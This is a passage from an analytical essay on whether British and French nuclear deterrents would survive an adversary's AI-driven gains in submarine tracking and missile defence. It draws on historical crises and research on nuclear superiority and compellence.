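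Each account probably describes a different attacker. A government that can wait and has little to gain has no reason to accept even a 3 per cent chance of losing a city, so the deterrent would hold against it until the last row. A government that expects to lose a war, or to suffer a nuclear attack anyway, would care more about whether retaliation would be crippling, so the deterrent might already have failed against it by the third row.

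### Whether tests could remove the doubt

The deterrent depends heavily on the attacker's doubt, so the attacker would want to reduce that doubt with exercises, simulations and advice from AI systems. A successful test should reassure the attacker only to the extent that it would have exposed real faults. If a test would expose half of the faults that could cause a joint failure, passing it should lower the doubt from 5 per cent to 2.6 per cent and the expected damage from 1.2 city strikes to 0.7. If it would expose only a tenth of them, the doubt should still be about 4.5 per cent. Repeating the test would not lower the doubt further if it missed the same faults every time.

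Submarine tracking is the easiest part of a first strike to check. An attacker that thinks it is following a British submarine can predict when the boat will return to port, then see whether it was right. Because British patrols now last five months or more, the attacker gets only a few such checks per boat over several years. It could check more often by sending a drone close enough to confirm the contact, but the crew might notice the drone and change how the boat patrols.

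The attacker cannot test its defences against a real British salvo. It can build copies of the missiles and decoys, but the copies depend on its own guesses about how the originals behave. A simulation has the same problem, because interceptors built on the same guesses as the simulation would perform well in it even if the guesses were wrong.

Acton's *Optimal Deterrence* argues that Lieber and Press made unrealistically favourable assumptions in studying how the United States might destroy North Korea's mobile missiles. North Korea could hide the missiles under bridges, in tunnels or beneath camouflage, and move them when no satellite or drone was overhead. Acton adds that advocates of counterforce often ignore the possibility that an enemy would launch its missiles on warning, or say only that their paper does not cover it.

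An AI adviser might expose faults that the planners had missed if a separate team built it from different data and gave it the job of finding ways for the attack to fail. An adviser trained on the same data as the tracking system would probably miss the same things, but its agreement would look like independent confirmation.

Better testing could justify a lower estimate of the chance of joint failure, but probably not one as low as the 0.1 per cent in the last row of the table. The greater danger for a small state is an attacker that thinks it has reached that figure. If an attacker in the third row's position wrongly put the chance at 0.1 per cent, it would expect 0.2 city strikes when the correct figure was 1.2. It might then attack, and Britain's deterrent would have failed even though Britain could still do enough damage to make the attack a mistake.

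Acton argues that the United States could not limit the damage from a nuclear war enough to make the war much more attractive, because enemies can shelter mobile missiles, fire on warning, and build more weapons than the United States can destroy. None of these options helps Britain much while its force depends on one submarine.

### From conquest to economic pressure

A state's nuclear threat is also less believable when the issue matters less to it. The next table keeps the attacker's capabilities from the worked example, including the 5 per cent chance of joint failure, and changes only the chance that the victim would fire. These chances are guesses for illustration.

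| Threat | Chance that the victim would fire | Average city strikes | What the force still deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 50% | 1.2 | Attackers that do not want the territory badly |
| Disarming strike that spares cities | 25% | 0.6 | Attacks on a bystander more than on a main rival |
| Limited strikes on military bases | 5% | 0.1 | Little |
| Blockade | 5% | 0.1 | Little at first, more if people begin to starve |
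| Seizure of outlying territory | 1% | 0.02 | Almost nothing |
| Economic pressure | 0.1% | 0.002 | Nothing |

If the submarine were safe and the attacker had no defences, every figure in the third column would be about 17 times higher. A 1 per cent chance that Britain would fire in a conflict over an outlying island would then mean 0.4 expected city strikes, enough in theory to make an aggressor hesitate. An AI lead would remove most of this deterrent effect.

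An attacker with one of the smaller aims might also leave the submarine alone. The smaller state would still have its whole arsenal, but any preparation to use it could provoke the disarming strike the attacker had held back. That threat would give the smaller state more reason to accept a limited loss and the attacker less reason to fear escalation.

Even against the two gravest threats, expected retaliation of at most 1.2 city strikes would protect the smaller state mainly from an attacker that did not need to win.

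### Attacks that nuclear weapons did not prevent

Past attacks on nuclear-armed states suggest that even a secure arsenal does little to deter limited attacks. The clearest case is Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in April 1982. Britain had kept a nuclear missile submarine on patrol since 1969, and Argentina could not find it or defend against its missiles. But Argentina's leaders did not believe that Britain would use nuclear weapons over islands with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants. Britain retook the islands with conventional forces.

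In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in Sinai and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but *Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, 2013) cites CIA reporting that Israel developed them later in 1967. Egypt and Syria were trying to recover lost territory, not to conquer Israel. Israel's weapons may have discouraged a more ambitious attack, but the two countries also lacked the military strength for one.

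Pakistan sent troops and militants into Indian-held territory near Kargil in 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. Kargil is a weaker test of whether a secure arsenal deters, because India's arsenal was not yet well developed. Higgins and colleagues cite declassified American documents indicating that India had not turned most of its nuclear material into weapons by about then. In May 2025 India struck deep inside Pakistan with conventional weapons. Perry World House describes that conflict, which lasted only days, as a rare conventional war between nuclear powers.

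These four cases are all failures of deterrence, so they cannot show how many attacks nuclear weapons prevented. But they show that an aggressor may act when it thinks its aims are too limited to provoke a nuclear response. In a crisis like the Falklands, a small state would lose little deterrence to an adversary's AI lead, because its arsenal would not have protected it anyway. It would have to rely on conventional forces and allies.

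### Whether superiority helps a state make demands

An attacker with an AI advantage might use its superiority to demand concessions without ever launching a first strike. Strategists call this compellence, which uses threats to make an opponent change its behaviour or give something up, whereas deterrence tries to prevent an action. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, argue that advocates of nuclear superiority confuse the two and treat weapons meant to prevent a catastrophe as tools for extracting concessions.

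The statistical evidence is mixed. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that states with more warheads than their opponents were more likely to win. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his later book, reports that states with nuclear superiority were more than ten times as likely as inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

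Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, examined more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, many by states without nuclear weapons. Nuclear states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and other states more than 30 per cent. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing territory, and that a state using them to gain something it has been living without would do itself more harm than the gain was worth.

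They also point out that the superior side won only 10 of Kroenig's 20 crises, which they compare to a coin flip. But by their own list, the inferior side won only two of the other ten, and eight had no winner. Some of the victories were also successes of deterrence. For example, the United States counts as the winner of the 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis, presumably because China did not attack Taiwan.

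In a passage that a reader quoted beneath Sechser and Fuhrmann's article, Kroenig in turn objected that almost nothing in their data predicted whether a threat would succeed, and that some results implied military weakness was an advantage. He took this as a sign that the data favoured weak states.

When Higgins and colleagues reanalysed Kroenig's figures, they found an error that made his result look more certain than it was. After they corrected it and adjusted for the small number of cases, the chance of a result this strong if nuclear superiority had no effect was about 7 per cent, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold. A secure second strike was more consistently associated with winning. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises, but their finding suggests a small state should care more about whether its weapons survive than how many it has.

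The size of the gap may matter too. The Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023) describes research by Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin, who tested many definitions of superiority. Having even one more warhead than the opponent seemed to help, but having at least twice as many did not. When the stronger state had at least 18 times as many, the weaker state deterred it 82 per cent of the time. When it had at least 50 times as many, the stronger state always failed, with one arguable exception.

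The study presents this as reassuring for Britain and France. Russia has almost 20 times as many usable warheads as Britain and 15 times as many as France. But there have been few crises between such unequal nuclear powers, and a weak state that refuses to back down probably cares unusually strongly about the issue, so the outcome may be explained by its determination rather than by the stronger state's extra warheads.

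This problem, known as selection, is central to *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024). A state that expects to lose a nuclear confrontation can give way before it begins. The states that do enter one tend to be well matched in commitment and capability, so comparing their arsenals does not predict who will win. Most of the crises in the other studies involved no nuclear threat. Downes and Glaser count only ten threats since 1945 that demanded a change and raised the possibility of nuclear use. Three succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat over Cuba in 1962 and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

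In the version of *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* published in *Security Studies*, Downes and Glaser expect nuclear superiority to help more when it comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan, because the target could not have taken it into account when it entered the conflict. Suppose a state with an AI lead secretly learned to track every British submarine, then proved it during a crisis by publishing their positions. Britain would have entered the crisis believing that it could retaliate, and would suddenly have to decide whether to back down.

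Pimpale thinks a state capable of a near-perfect first strike would have enormous leverage even if it never used a nuclear weapon, because it could credibly threaten to win almost any war. The statistical studies are not enough to tell whether he is right, because they mostly compare the sizes of arsenals, and a state can have 20 times as many warheads as its opponent without being able to disarm it. The studies give a state with a small arsenal good reason not to fear an opponent just because it has more warheads, but little reason to feel safe if its own weapons could no longer survive a first strike.

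Trying to gain this advantage could also endanger the stronger state. In *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security*, Debs (2026) uses a mathematical model of bargaining to show that greater nuclear capabilities clearly improve a state's security only in narrow circumstances. Capabilities that make striking first more attractive may win the state a better peaceful settlement, but only by raising the risk of disaster.

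### Imperfect protection, or only time

Hoell concludes that small forces would keep some deterrent value without American protection, though less than before. He thinks they would deter "imperfectly, and at growing cost", by preserving enough uncertainty to make aggression riskier. Without that protection, small arsenals in small countries would be an obvious target for a disarming strike, and their owners would have few options between doing nothing and attacking cities.

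The worked example supports Hoell's conclusion up to a point. A submarine that will probably be sunk, carrying warheads that interceptors will probably stop, can still threaten an average of more than one strike on a city. But Hoell is mainly considering Russia's present forces, not an attacker with near-perfect counterforce, and he accepts that small forces are unproven against a nuclear superpower without American support. His conclusion applies to an attacker with an AI advantage only while that attacker seriously doubts that its own systems will work.

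He suggests that neighbouring nuclear states could protect one another by coordinating their targets and sharing early warning. For example, Britain and France might assign their submarines to target cities and industry, and use French aircraft for smaller strikes meant as warnings. An attacker would then have more to destroy and more governments whose responses it had to predict.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is more pessimistic. It accepts that a disarming strike would probably remain too uncertain to be worth the risk, but argues that a nuclear deterrent mostly gives a state time. A state with its own advanced AI can use that time to develop new ways to hide or deliver its weapons, which creates more uncertainty and extends that time. A state without advanced AI would fall further behind until its deterrent no longer worked.

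On this argument, China could probably protect itself, because it has a strong AI industry. Russia has a much larger arsenal, but its economy and weapons would eventually become obsolete unless another country supplied it with AI. Smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to overcome, since they have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries for trade and technology.

Some of the new delivery methods the essay mentions would not use missiles, such as torpedoes aimed at coastal cities and warheads smuggled into the attacker's country in advance. Orbiting interceptors could not stop either, so even a rumour of such weapons might make an attacker less confident. Smuggling warheads would be extremely dangerous for the state that did it, because their discovery could start the war they were meant to prevent.

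Whether Britain and France could use the time depends on when they start. On Pimpale's estimates, a government that waited until it saw the attacker's programme would have no time to add submarines and would have to rely on quicker measures, such as new patrol patterns and better decoys. A treaty is less likely to help because, as Pimpale points out, the leading state has no incentive to sign one that benefits only the lagging state.

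The buying-time argument is weaker where it assumes that a country without its own AI industry gains little from delay. In a few years, a rival could close the gap, a hostile government could lose power or an alliance could form. The attacker would use the same years to improve its sensors and interceptors, but the table of the submarine's chances suggests that further improvements would eventually make little difference unless the attacker also became more certain that they would work.

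The argument is stronger for pressure short of a nuclear attack. A state with a large lead could make one small demand after another, sabotage its rival's industry in ways that are hard to trace, and outgrow it economically, without giving it a good enough reason to fire. The essay admits that this strategy is risky, because leaders do not always react in proportion, and pride or fear for their own survival could turn a minor demand into a nuclear crisis. A patient attacker that avoided humiliating its target would face less of this risk, and a submarine full of warheads would do little to stop it.
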